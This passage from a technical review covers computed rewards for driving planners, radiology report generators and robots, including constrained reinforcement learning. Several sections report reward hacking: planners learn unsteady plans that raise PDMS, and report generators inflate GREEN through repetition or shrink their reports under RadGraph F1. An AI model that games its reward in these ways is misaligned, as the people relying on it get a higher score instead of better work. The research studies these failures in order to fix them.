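Developers can also use PDMS directly as the reward, without building pairs. Suppose GRPO compares four plans for one scene. One is perfect, one is slightly slow, one follows another car too closely and one leaves the road. Their scores are 1, 0.917, 0.583 and 0, which give advantages of +0.95, +0.74, −0.11 and −1.59. The plan that leaves the road has the largest effect on the update.

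On an ordinary stretch of road, all the plans may be safe and comfortable. The collision, road, time-to-collision and comfort terms then equal 1 for every plan, and only the progress term differs between plans. Training therefore rewards the planner for getting further along the road, even if the extra distance is of little use to the passenger.

ReCogDrive, a planner with versions of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with PDMS as the reward. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the second stage raised the smaller version's PDMS from 86.3 to 90.5 on a 100-point scale and the larger version's from 86.9 to 90.3. The smaller version gained 4.2 points, compared with 1.2 for DriveDPO's preference stage, but this doesn't show which method is better, because DriveDPO had already learned from PDMS before that stage and started from a higher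 score.

Qwen-Drive changes the reward slightly. It weights progress, time to collision and comfort at 6, 4 and 2, and adds a reward for staying close to the recorded path, which is another way of using human driving to guide behaviour that the formula does not cover.

### Behaviour that PDMS does not measure

*When the Score Becomes the Target*, a September 2026 study by researchers at the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, examined what happens to a planner's driving when its score improves. Zhu and colleagues first tested the missing direction term directly. They shifted paths that followed the route correctly sideways onto the wrong side of the road, without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both paths avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made almost equal progress and had the same time-to-collision and comfort scores.

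The wrong-way paths travelled an average of 8.80 m against the traffic, yet the average PDMS of the two groups differed by only 0.00002. When the researchers recalculated the scores with direction included, giving direction a weight of 5 lowered the wrong-way paths' scores by 0.278. Multiplying the score by the direction term, as EPDMS does, lowered them by 0.797.

They also compared released planners from before and after reward training, on about 12,000 test scenes. DiffusionDriveV2 is the successor to DiffusionDrive, a diffusion planner trained by imitation. NoRD is a vision-language-action model that drives without writing out its reasoning. The table's direction and lane-keeping columns show average scores for those two checks.

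| Planner | PDMS | Direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive → V2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
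| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Heading jitter measures how unsteadily a path turns by adding up the changes in turning from one half-second to the next, in radians. A straight line or a steady curve has a jitter of 0, while a path that swings about 6 degrees to one side and back, changing direction every half-second, has a jitter of 1.2. The measure can exaggerate small movements when a car is hardly moving, but a second measure also worsened. When ReCogDrive-2B's plans were smoothed, the point that moved most in each plan shifted by an average of 0.105 m before reinforcement learning and 0.288 m after it.

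PDMS has a comfort term, but it rarely affects the score. Across 291,504 evaluations of different planners, the comfort check failed 410 times. One of its six limits, on sideways acceleration, can't be exceeded because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. Gentle and rough driving get the same comfort score as long as the car stays within the limits.

This leaves many plans with equal scores. DiffusionDriveV2 generates 800 candidate plans per scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, two or more plans tied for the highest PDMS. The average tie involved about 147 plans. Reinforcement learning on PDMS does not train the planner to prefer the smoothest of these.

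The simulated controller also smooths out some of the roughness in the plans. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDriveV2's plans, removing at least 70% of the jitter, the average PDMS changed by less than 0.01. The score therefore gave almost no incentive for smooth plans.

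The simulated motion itself can also become rougher. Training with a similar reward improved the overall score of the planner Plan-R1 in closed-loop tests on the nuPlan simulator. In tests with non-reacting traffic, its average peak jerk along the road rose by 18%, but how often it passed the comfort check did not clearly change.

### Gains that depend on how the car follows the plan

An unsteady plan may not matter if the car has a good controller. To test this, Zhu and colleagues ran the planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves. The planners replanned every half-second for four seconds. The 288 difficult test scenes came from a set of another planner's failures, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

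Each planner drove every scene in two ways. In the first, a controller steered a model of the car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the second, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan said it should be half a second later, at the speed the plan implied. The first plan in each scene was identical under both. The table shows PDMS before and after reward training:

| Planner | With a controller | Change | With playback | Change |
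|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |

Reward training helped three of the four considerably with the controller, but did them about as much harm or more without it. Without the controller, Qwen-Drive's score fell the most, although its plans had become only slightly more unsteady. The number of scenes in which it left the road rose from 26 to 111 with playback but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller.

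Zhu and colleagues traced how this happened in an earlier set of playback runs. Most of the reward-trained Qwen-Drive's plans had the car speed up and then slow down. But the planner made a new plan after half a second, before the slowdown began, and the new plan again started with a higher speed. On average, each new plan set a speed 2.2 m/s higher than the previous plan had set for the same moment. In one scene, the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s (about 18 to 62 km/h) in four seconds and left the road at a junction. The imitation-trained version stopped and then drove on safely.

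A separate test supports the idea that replanning matters. When the reward-trained Qwen-Drive had to keep its first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only 0.005. NAVSIM's first version also allows only one plan, so it can't reveal this kind of failure.

The playback results don't show that these planners would drive worse on a road, because playback moves the car to the exact position in its plan, which a real car with a controller can't do. Zhu and colleagues also point out that there is nothing wrong with a planner and controller working well together. But the improvement then comes from the combination, so a manufacturer that fitted the same planner to a car with a different controller would need to test it again.

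The experiment was also limited by its short scenes, their selection for difficulty, and traffic that didn't react. Reacting traffic probably wouldn't have changed the outcome for playback. In the earlier runs, ReCogDrive-2B lost 0.248 with reacting traffic and Qwen-Drive lost 0.358.

### NoRD and the proposed remedies

NoRD shows that reinforcement learning on PDMS doesn't have to make driving less steady. It trained a planner with PDMS rewards and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores. The planner improved on every measure in the first table, and it gained with both the controller and playback.

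Most of the planner's higher progress score came from avoiding serious failures. PDMS counts progress as 0 when a car leaves the road or has a serious collision. The share of plans that avoided both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Average progress among those plans stayed at about 0.85, and the planner drove slightly slower.

NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths based on human driving, so training can't teach it to produce a new, unsteady one. Zhu and colleagues consider this a possible explanation but did not test it. NoRD also started from a low level. Even after reinforcement learning, its PDMS of 0.846 was below what the other planners in the table had reached by imitation alone, and its jitter of 0.78 was still higher than theirs. A weaker planner has more obvious faults, such as often leaving the road, that it can correct to raise its score.

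The most direct remedy is to add what the score leaves out. Evidence for this comes from TOAD, which searches for a higher-scoring plan while the car is driving instead of changing the planner. When TOAD picked the plan with the highest predicted PDMS, direction scores fell from 0.94 to 0.91 after one round of search. When a different version included direction in its target, the average direction score rose slightly. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the added term may not be the only cause.

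The gains also look smaller on a broader score. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, ReCogDrive-2B's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDriveV2's lead over its predecessor almost disappeared. In the full two-stage EPDMS test, neither version of ReCogDrive nor Qwen-Drive had a clear gain from reinforcement learning, though NoRD's overall score rose from 0.178 to 0.257. In the first stage, the share of scenes in which ReCogDrive-2B's successive plans were consistent fell from 76% to 33%.

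Training on the broader score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Xing and colleagues trained one version of their planner, Vault, with EPDMS, which includes a consistency check. It made more progress than any other planner in their comparison, but its successive plans were consistent in only 76.2% of scenes, compared with 90.1% for human drivers and 87.7% for DiffusionDrive, which learned by imitation. A planner can still score well on EPDMS by trading some consistency for progress.

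Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort check with a continuous one may not be enough either. When Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous versions, DiffusionDriveV2 kept 65% to 98% of its lead over DiffusionDrive. All three still measured comfort after the controller had smoothed the motion.

The researchers therefore recommend altering plans, as in their wrong-way test, to find which errors a score misses before anyone trains on it. They also want developers to report continuous measures of both the planned and the executed motion, and to test planners with repeated replanning and more than one way of following the plan. They recommend repeating these checks whenever the score changes. The study used released planners without retraining them, so it doesn't show how much a reward designed this way would improve driving.

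### Scores close to the human driver's

PDMS is also becoming less useful for comparing the best planners. In the results that Xing and colleagues collected, Vault scored 94.6, CLOVER 94.5, and DrivoR and Drive-JEPA 93.7, while the human driver scored 94.8. Yang and colleagues list EvaDrive at 94.9, slightly above the human. Vault's score ranged from 94.52 to 94.60 across five training runs that differed only in random seed, so its lead over CLOVER is about the size of that variation.

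Similar scores can also come from different kinds of driving. The human driver has perfect scores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and loses points almost entirely because of a progress score of 87.5. Vault makes up for its mistakes with a progress score of 92.9. Its collision score of 99.0 and road score of 98.8 mean that it causes a collision in at least 120 of the roughly 12,000 test scenes and leaves the road in about 145. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Vault, because the benchmark excludes scenes in which the human scored badly.

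Vault's training encourages this extra progress. The program saves plans that achieve a perfect PDMS, and the planner learns to produce similar ones. A perfect score requires maximum progress, so the saved plans can go farther than the human did. In two of the paper's examples, Vault overtakes a vehicle on the right where the human driver stayed behind it. PDMS rewards the extra distance, but the simulation can't show how the other driver would have reacted.

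Yang and colleagues suggest using harder scenes and comparing the score's individual terms as well as its total. The two-stage EPDMS test on NAVSIM's difficult "navhard" scenes leaves much more room for improvement. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD all scored between 0.25 and 0.31 on it.

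## Computed clinical scores as the reward for reports and images

Scoring a driving plan requires a map and the positions of other road users, while scoring a radiology report requires a good report to compare it with. Hospital archives hold many such reports because radiologists write them during routine care. A program can therefore compare a model's draft with the archived report for the same scan without taking any new specialist time. MIMIC-CXR, which Lu and colleagues describe as the largest public dataset for chest X-ray reporting, contains 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations.

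Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *CheXalign* that archived reports also make automatic judging technically easier, because the judge only has to compare two texts. Without a report, it would have to read the X-ray itself, and good judges of that kind are hard to obtain. However, a reward based on the report measures agreement with what a radiologist wrote, which can differ from what the scan shows.

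### What the main scores count

The simplest scores, such as BLEU, count the words and short phrases that two texts share. Suppose the archived report reads "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. Three possible drafts compare with it as follows:

| Draft | Word overlap | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." | 0.91 | 0.67 |
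| "Left effusion, small in size. Pneumothorax is not seen." | 0.53 | 1 |
| "Large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | 0.67 | 1 |

Word overlap here is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts. The draft that omits "no" wrongly reports a condition that can need emergency treatment, but it scores 10/11 because all five of its words appear in the archived report. The reworded draft is correct but has the lowest overlap.

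The label column works like CheXbert F1, a widely used clinical score. CheXbert is a classifier that reads a report and assigns 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities such as pneumonia, fracture and an enlarged heart, and the other two are "support devices" and "no finding". A program labels both reports and counts the positive labels they share (TP), those only the draft has (FP) and those only the archived report has (FN):

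$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

The draft without the "no" shares the effusion label and adds a pneumothorax, so its score is 2/3. Across a test set, the micro average pools the counts for all labels, so common conditions dominate it. The macro average is the mean of each label's F1, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one.

The last draft gets a perfect score although it describes a large effusion on the wrong side of the chest, because CheXbert has no labels for side or size. RadGraph F1 is more detailed. It breaks each report into findings, body parts and the relations between them, such as "left" describing "effusion", and measures how much of this structure the two reports share.

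GREEN uses a language model to compare the reports and list the matching findings and the clinically significant errors. RadCliQ combines four other measures: RadGraph F1, the similarity of CheXbert's internal representations of the two reports, BLEU, and BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. Its developers fitted the combination to radiologists' error counts, like those in the ReXVal dataset, so a lower score is better. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) reports that RadCliQ agrees with experts better than its main components do alone. RadCliQ therefore contains some specialist judgement, which developers can reuse for any number of reports.

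### Preference pairs without clinicians

CheXalign uses these scores to build preference pairs. For each X-ray, the model writes four reports, and a program scores them against the archived report with either GREEN or BERTScore. The highest-scoring report is used as the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected output. If all four scores are equal, the program drops the X-ray. Both reports in a pair come from the same model, so they differ less in style than a draft and an archived report do.

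Hein and colleagues tested the method on CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model, with 80,000 training scans. They evaluated it with CheXbert F1, which they had not used to choose the pairs. With KTO, the average of four versions of this score rose from 47.9 to 51.7 for pairs chosen using GREEN and to 54.6 for pairs chosen using BERTScore. The team had not expected BERTScore, a general-purpose text measure, to beat GREEN, a clinical one.

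With CheXagent-2, a stronger model, the order reversed. DPO with GREEN raised the average from 55.1 to 56.4, while DPO with BERTScore left it nearly unchanged at 55.0. Each result comes from a single training run, and most of the differences for CheXagent-2 were not statistically significant. Training did not damage the models' other skills, such as answering questions about X-rays.

Some of the gains from this kind of training may not come from the judge. Samokhin and colleagues report improvements of up to 5% on clinical scores with randomly built pairs, which need no scoring.

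RRG-DPO also works without clinicians. Hu and colleagues describe it in one place as retrieving its preference pairs from the training database, and in another as preferring archived reports to the model's incorrect drafts. In their tests on an existing report generator, RRG-DPO raised macro CheXbert F1 from 0.389 to 0.415. MMedPO, which weights pairs by clinical relevance, scored slightly higher at 0.420.

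Hu and colleagues' method, DPO-Clin, reached 0.437. It lists the errors in the generator's draft by matching its medical terms with those in the archived report. GPT-4o then corrects the findings but keeps the draft's style, and the corrected version becomes the preferred output. When Hu and colleagues instead used the raw archived reports as the preferred outputs, on a second generator, word overlap rose slightly but micro CheXbert F1 fell from 0.654 to 0.638. Training with a simpler version of the method, in which GPT-4o did not receive the list of errors, lowered the generator's micro F1 from 0.627 to 0.615.

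DPO-Clin also finds a second X-ray for which the uncorrected draft would be true. It trains the model to prefer the corrected report for the original image and the uncorrected draft for the second. The model can't satisfy both preferences by favouring certain phrases, so it has to use the images. When ordinary DPO replaced this two-image training, macro F1 was 0.420.

### How GREEN came to reward repetition

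When Hein and colleagues chose their training settings by GREEN, the average length of CheXagent's reports after DPO rose from 56 words to 140. Most of the added text was repetition. The preferred reports in the training pairs were on average only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones, but training amplified this bias towards length.

Repetition could raise such a score. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is the number of matching findings divided by matches plus errors. A report with three matches and two errors scores 0.6. If it repeats each correct finding and the language model counts the repeats as new matches, the score rises to 6/8, or 0.75, although the report contains no new information.

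Hein and colleagues tried two corrections. Length-controlled GREEN divides the score by the draft's length relative to the archived report, whenever the draft is longer:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{relative length},\ 1)}$$

A draft with a GREEN of 0.6 that is twice as long as the archived report therefore gets 0.3. The other correction, length-controlled DPO, adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the σ of the DPO loss, where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected reports. When the preferred report is longer, this term lowers the loss, which weakens the training signal to increase that report's probability.

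Changing the loss did not shorten the reports enough while the team still used GREEN to choose settings, and the reports averaged 112 words. When the team chose settings with LC-GREEN, the average fell to 69 words for ordinary DPO and 54 for the length-controlled version. The team did not rebuild the preference pairs with LC-GREEN because of the computation required.

LC-GREEN penalizes a long report that adds correct detail as much as one that repeats itself. It does not penalize reports for being too short, and relies on GREEN to detect what they leave out.

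### References to earlier scans

A model can also learn from archived reports to invent comparisons with earlier scans. In one of Hein and colleagues' examples, preference training corrected two errors about the lungs, but the new report also called the heart "enlarged but stable", which implies such a comparison.

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used archived reports as the rejected outputs and edited versions of them as the preferred outputs. GPT-4 edited about 20,000 reports to remove comparisons with prior exams, changing "Consolidation has worsened", for example, to "Consolidation is present". The program deleted lines that contained only a comparison.

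The two reports in a pair are otherwise almost identical, so ordinary DPO also penalizes correct sentences that happen to appear in the rejected one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested a weighted version, which replaces each report's log-probability in the DPO loss with

$$f(y) = \sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for words in lines that refer to an earlier scan and in the rewritten versions of those lines, and γ for all other words. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the unchanged lines.

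| Model | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | Reports with a major error (expert review) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.34 | 64% |
| Imitation of the edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 70% |

Training the model to imitate the edited reports barely reduced the false comparisons, although it raised RadGraph F1 from 0.20 to 0.26. Reducing the false comparisons also required training on the rejected examples, even though GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans from the training reports.

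The line counts come from a keyword search over 1,383 examinations. A radiologist or radiology resident checked 33 of these without knowing which model had written each report. The γ = 0.5 setting removed the most false comparisons but also produced the most reports with major errors, 28 of the 33 compared with 21 before training. RadGraph F1 also fell at this setting. Because γ = 0.5 lies between the other two settings, its stronger effect on false comparisons and major errors may partly reflect chance or the checkpoint that the team selected for testing. The improvement should also be judged against the original model's error rate, since nearly two-thirds of its reports contained an error likely to affect the patient's care.

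### Reinforcement learning on disease labels

Lu and colleagues used CheXbert F1 directly as the reward for GRPO. Ordinary GRPO gives every word in a report the same advantage, so "there is" gets as much credit as "effusion". Their method, DiTPO, multiplies the report's advantage $A_i$ by a separate weight for the word at position t:

$$A_i^t = A_i\,(1 + \beta\, s_i^t)$$

A program computes the importance $s_i^t$ by measuring how strongly a small change in that word would affect CheXbert's scores for the diseases in the archived report. Suppose a report has an advantage of +1.2 and β is 1. A word with an importance of 0.8 gets an advantage of 2.16, while one with an importance of 0.05 gets 1.26. In a report with a negative advantage, more important words get a larger penalty.

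To check the weights, the team hid the 10% of words with the highest weights in 10,000 reports. This changed 32.7% of CheXbert's labels, compared with 16.4% when the hidden words were chosen at random. However, the calculation covers only diseases recorded as present in the archived report. If a patient has no pneumothorax and a draft drops the "no" before "pneumothorax", the method does not specifically increase the penalty for that false alarm.

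Lu and colleagues also looked for the most useful training scans. The model wrote ten reports for each scan, and CheXbert labelled them. If five of the ten mention an effusion, the standard deviation for that label is 0.5, and if all ten or none do, it is 0. The sum of these values over all labels is the scan's diversity score, and the program samples high-scoring scans more often during training. This reduced the share of GRPO groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal, from 35.5% to 16.9%. The score requires no archived reports, but it gives low priority to any disease that the model misses every time.

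| Method | Training data | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | All | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| GRPO | 20% | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
| DiTPO | All | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| DiTPO | 20%, selected for diversity | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model's CheXbert F1 was 0.385. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the label score, and the word weights added about 0.01. Lu and colleagues' finding on data quality and quantity comes from the last two rows, which support it only for the score used as the reward. Training on the selected fifth of the data instead of all of it lowered GREEN by 17% and RadGraph F1 by 20%.

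Ordinary GRPO's CheXbert F1 also fell by only 0.005 when it used a fifth of the data. This suggests that many scans are redundant for learning 14 labels, whichever scans the developers keep. The results don't include DiTPO on a random fifth, so they don't show how much the selection contributed.

A reward based only on labels also does little to improve the writing. With CheXbert F1 as the only reward, the selected-data model had a BLEU-4 score of 0.046. Adding a BLEU reward from the start raised this to 0.081 but lowered CheXbert F1 from 0.514 to 0.510. Training on labels first and adding BLEU later gave a BLEU-4 score of 0.097 and a CheXbert F1 of 0.516, so the team adopted that order.

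### Four rewards for the same model

Gundersen and colleagues compared rewards most directly. They started from RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitation to interpret chest X-rays, and trained it with GRPO on four scores. One of these, GLEU, measures shared words and phrases, as BLEU does.

| Reward | Micro CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
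|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph F1 improved that score slightly and made every other score worse. The reports shrank to less than half their original length. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking, which also affected driving planners trained on PDMS. The model may have learned to write only the few statements it was most certain would match. Training on RadCliQ raised RadGraph F1 much more than training on RadGraph F1 itself did. The version of RadGraph F1 used as the reward was stricter than the one used in the test, which gives partial credit.

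Using RadCliQ as the reward gave the best results on four of the seven scores in the full comparison: RadCliQ itself, RadGraph F1, micro CheXbert F1 and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Two of these scores are closely related to components of RadCliQ, and the lead on ROUGE-L was only 29.9 to 29.8.

None of the four rewards included GREEN, so it is a fairer test. Training with GLEU gave the best GREEN score, although Gundersen and colleagues warn that GREEN may favour longer reports. As in CheXalign, a measure of text similarity was almost as useful for training as a clinical score. This may be because radiologists use many stock phrases, so a draft that matches the wording of the archived report often matches its findings too. Rewards that combine several measures also seem harder to exploit, because a very short report that scores well on one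 measure loses points on others.

The gains were smaller for rare conditions. After training on RadCliQ, RadVLM had a macro CheXbert F1 of 33.4, below CheXagent-2 (38.7) and LLaVA-Rad (39.2), both of which it had beaten on micro F1. The same training raised the micro F1 of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, from 35.3 to 47.4, but its macro F1 only from 20.4 to 22.3. Rare diseases appear in few ordinary scans, so they have little effect on a reward averaged over those scans.

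Researchers disagree about whether to reward the model's reasoning as well. Gundersen and colleagues had a version of RadVLM write out its reasoning before the report, and it did no better. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier rewards for checking only the final output and not the reasoning. *SDR* (2026) argues that step-by-step checks make less sense for chest X-rays, because the findings in a report don't necessarily follow from one another. Its reward compares the two reports' findings as unordered sets.

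### Scores for images

Computed rewards can also train models that locate findings or generate scans. Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM to draw boxes around body parts and abnormalities. The reward was based on the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. A nearly correct box therefore gets partial credit, whereas imitation learning treats its coordinates as wrong tokens. Precision at locating anatomy rose from 11.1% to 79.0% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, but only from 82.1% to 84.5% for RadVLM, which had already learned the task by imitation. This training needs images with marked boxes, which ordinary archived reports do not supply.

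CXRL (2024) was an earlier use of reinforcement learning for generating X-rays. It trained a diffusion model with several rewards specific to chest X-rays, covering the patient's posture and signs of disease.

*JustLLMGRPO* (2026) trains a language model to rewrite the requests given to an image generator, while leaving the generator unchanged. The language model proposes several versions of a request, the generator makes an image from each, and GRPO reinforces the versions whose images score best on radiology-based measures. On the CheXGenBench benchmark, this reduced the distance between the overall statistics of real and synthetic images from 54.2 to 26.8, as measured by RadDINO, a network for analysing X-rays.

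That distance describes a whole set of images, so it can't show whether a particular image contains the requested disease. A rewriter could even improve the distance by replacing unusual requests with common ones. *JustLLMGRPO* found that unrestricted rewriting made images match the original requests less well. The language model's instructions therefore require it to keep the meaning and add no clinical facts. With these limits, the images still matched the original requests and were also more useful for training disease classifiers.

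### Missed findings and unequal harms

A reward computed from an archived report can penalize a model for finding something the radiologist missed. Suppose the patient with the small effusion also has a lung nodule that the radiologist overlooked. A draft that reports both has one matching label and one extra label, so its F1 is 0.67, the same as the draft that falsely reported a pneumothorax. If the model's other drafts mention only the effusion, GRPO makes the correct report less likely.

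The same happens when a radiologist saw something but did not think it worth mentioning. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts any condition the report leaves out as absent. A CT scan, a later diagnosis or a second reading of the original scan could correct some of these labels, but would add back the cost that archived reports avoid.

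F1 also treats all errors alike. Missing a pneumothorax lowers the score as much as reporting one that isn't there, although the first mistake could leave a patient without urgent treatment and the second might lead to an unnecessary scan. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, address part of this by giving each condition c a weight $w_c$ that is larger for dangerous conditions. Their reward for the report's conclusion is

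$$r = \sum_c w_c\,(\text{TP}_c - \text{FN}_c - \text{FP}_c)$$

Each term is 1 if its outcome occurred for condition c and 0 otherwise. Adding this reward to the rest of the method raised F1 from 0.368 to 0.394.

The weights make errors on dangerous conditions count more, but a miss and a false alarm on the same condition get the same penalty. Suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to a condition being present. The average reward is $w_c(2p-1)$ for reporting it and $-w_c\,p$ for leaving it out, so reporting is better whenever $p$ is above 1/3, regardless of $w_c$. Under this part of the reward, the model should therefore need the same probability to report a pneumothorax as to report a minor condition. If the penalty for a miss were five times the penalty for a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 1/7.

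Chen and colleagues let the user adjust the balance. Precision is the share of reported conditions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual conditions that the report includes. Their clinical reward combines the two:

$$R = \lambda\,\text{precision} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{recall}$$

Suppose a patient has five conditions. A cautious draft reports four conditions, three of them correctly, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. A more inclusive draft reports eight, including all five that the patient has, so its precision is 0.625 and its recall is 1. With λ = 0.3, the inclusive draft scores higher, at 0.89 to 0.65. With λ = 1, the cautious draft scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.63.

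During training, the model receives a random value of λ as an input with each example. *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization* had already trained a model this way, with random weights for fluency and accuracy. A hospital can then change λ without retraining the model. Chen and colleagues suggest high recall for screening, where missing an abnormality is the main concern, and high precision for confirming a diagnosis.

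On MIMIC-CXR, precision rose and recall fell steadily as λ increased. The best F1 was 0.571, at λ = 0.3, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.656. At that setting, about half of the positive labels in the generated reports disagreed with the labels in the archived reports. This F1 cannot be compared with Lu and colleagues' 0.516, because Chen and colleagues pooled the labels from all reports, while Lu and colleagues calculated F1 for each report.

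A single value of λ applies to all 14 labels, so a hospital can't favor recall for pneumothorax and precision for old fractures. Someone also has to choose the value, and the archive doesn't record which errors harmed patients. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the settings with radiologists and list a reader study as future work.

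## Safety as a constraint instead of a preference

In a report generator, the weight between precision and recall determines how much one kind of error counts relative to the other. Weighted rewards for cars and robots similarly determine how much success offsets a given harm. If a robot earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 0.01 for each collision, it can offset more collisions by finishing more often. PDMS prevents this tradeoff for serious collisions within a scene, but not across scenes.

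Some researchers set a limit on harm first and then look for the most capable policy within it, rather than trading harm against performance. One reason is that physical harm is often permanent. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's movement can't be taken back after it has hurt someone, whereas a filter can catch a chatbot's bad answer.

### Setting the limit and finding the price

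The formal version is called a constrained Markov decision process. It has two separate totals for each attempt at a task, a reward for success and a cost for harm. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the average total reward under policy π, $J_c(\pi)$ for the average total cost, and b for the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't handle the limit directly, so developers usually turn it into a price with the Lagrangian method:

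$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. λ rises when the average cost is above b and falls when it is below b, but never goes below 0.

Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time at an average cost of 10, policy B succeeds 80% of the time at an average cost of 2, and the limit is 3. We can ignore the term λb because it is the same for both. At λ = 0.01, A is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 and B is worth 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78, so training favours A even though it exceeds the limit. At λ = 0.0125 both are worth 0.775, and at any higher λ training favours B.

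A developer who fixes the penalty weight in advance has to guess it, but the Lagrangian method finds it during training. Suppose the weight, λ, starts at 0 and changes each round by 0.001 times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. Policy A is 7 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.007 and then 0.014, and training switches to policy B. B is 1 under, so λ falls to 0.013 and then 0.012, and training switches back to A. λ then settles into a cycle of eight rounds, one with A and seven with B, and the average cost is exactly 3, the limit. A neural network changes gradually instead of jumping between two policies, but λ can swing in a similar way. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists these swings among the method's weaknesses.

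A limit also provides no incentive to reduce harm further once the policy is below it. A third policy with 81% success and a cost of 2.9 would be chosen over B, although B causes nearly a third less harm and its success rate is only one percentage point lower. If the limit is so strict that a robot can meet it only by staying still, the robot will learn not to move.

### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the Lagrangian method to a wheeled robot with an arm, working in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one, which combines the two. Its policy, a vision-language-action model called SPOC, had learned by imitation. The team defined five kinds of unsafe event:

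| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot gets stuck in a tight space or keeps hitting its sides |
| Blind spot | It hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see |
| Fragile collection | It damages items close to the one it is handling |
| Critical point | It knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches a hazard such as a lit stove |

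The simulator checks a logical rule for each event. The rules for corners and dangerous equipment apply to a single moment, and each violation adds 1 to the cost at that step. The other three rules apply to a sequence of moments, and a violation adds 1 to the cost at the last step of the sequence. If the robot nudges a table and a knife drops ten steps later, the cost is added when the knife drops, and the robot has to learn during training that the nudge caused it. Zhang and colleagues leave a better way of linking costs to the actions that caused them for future work.

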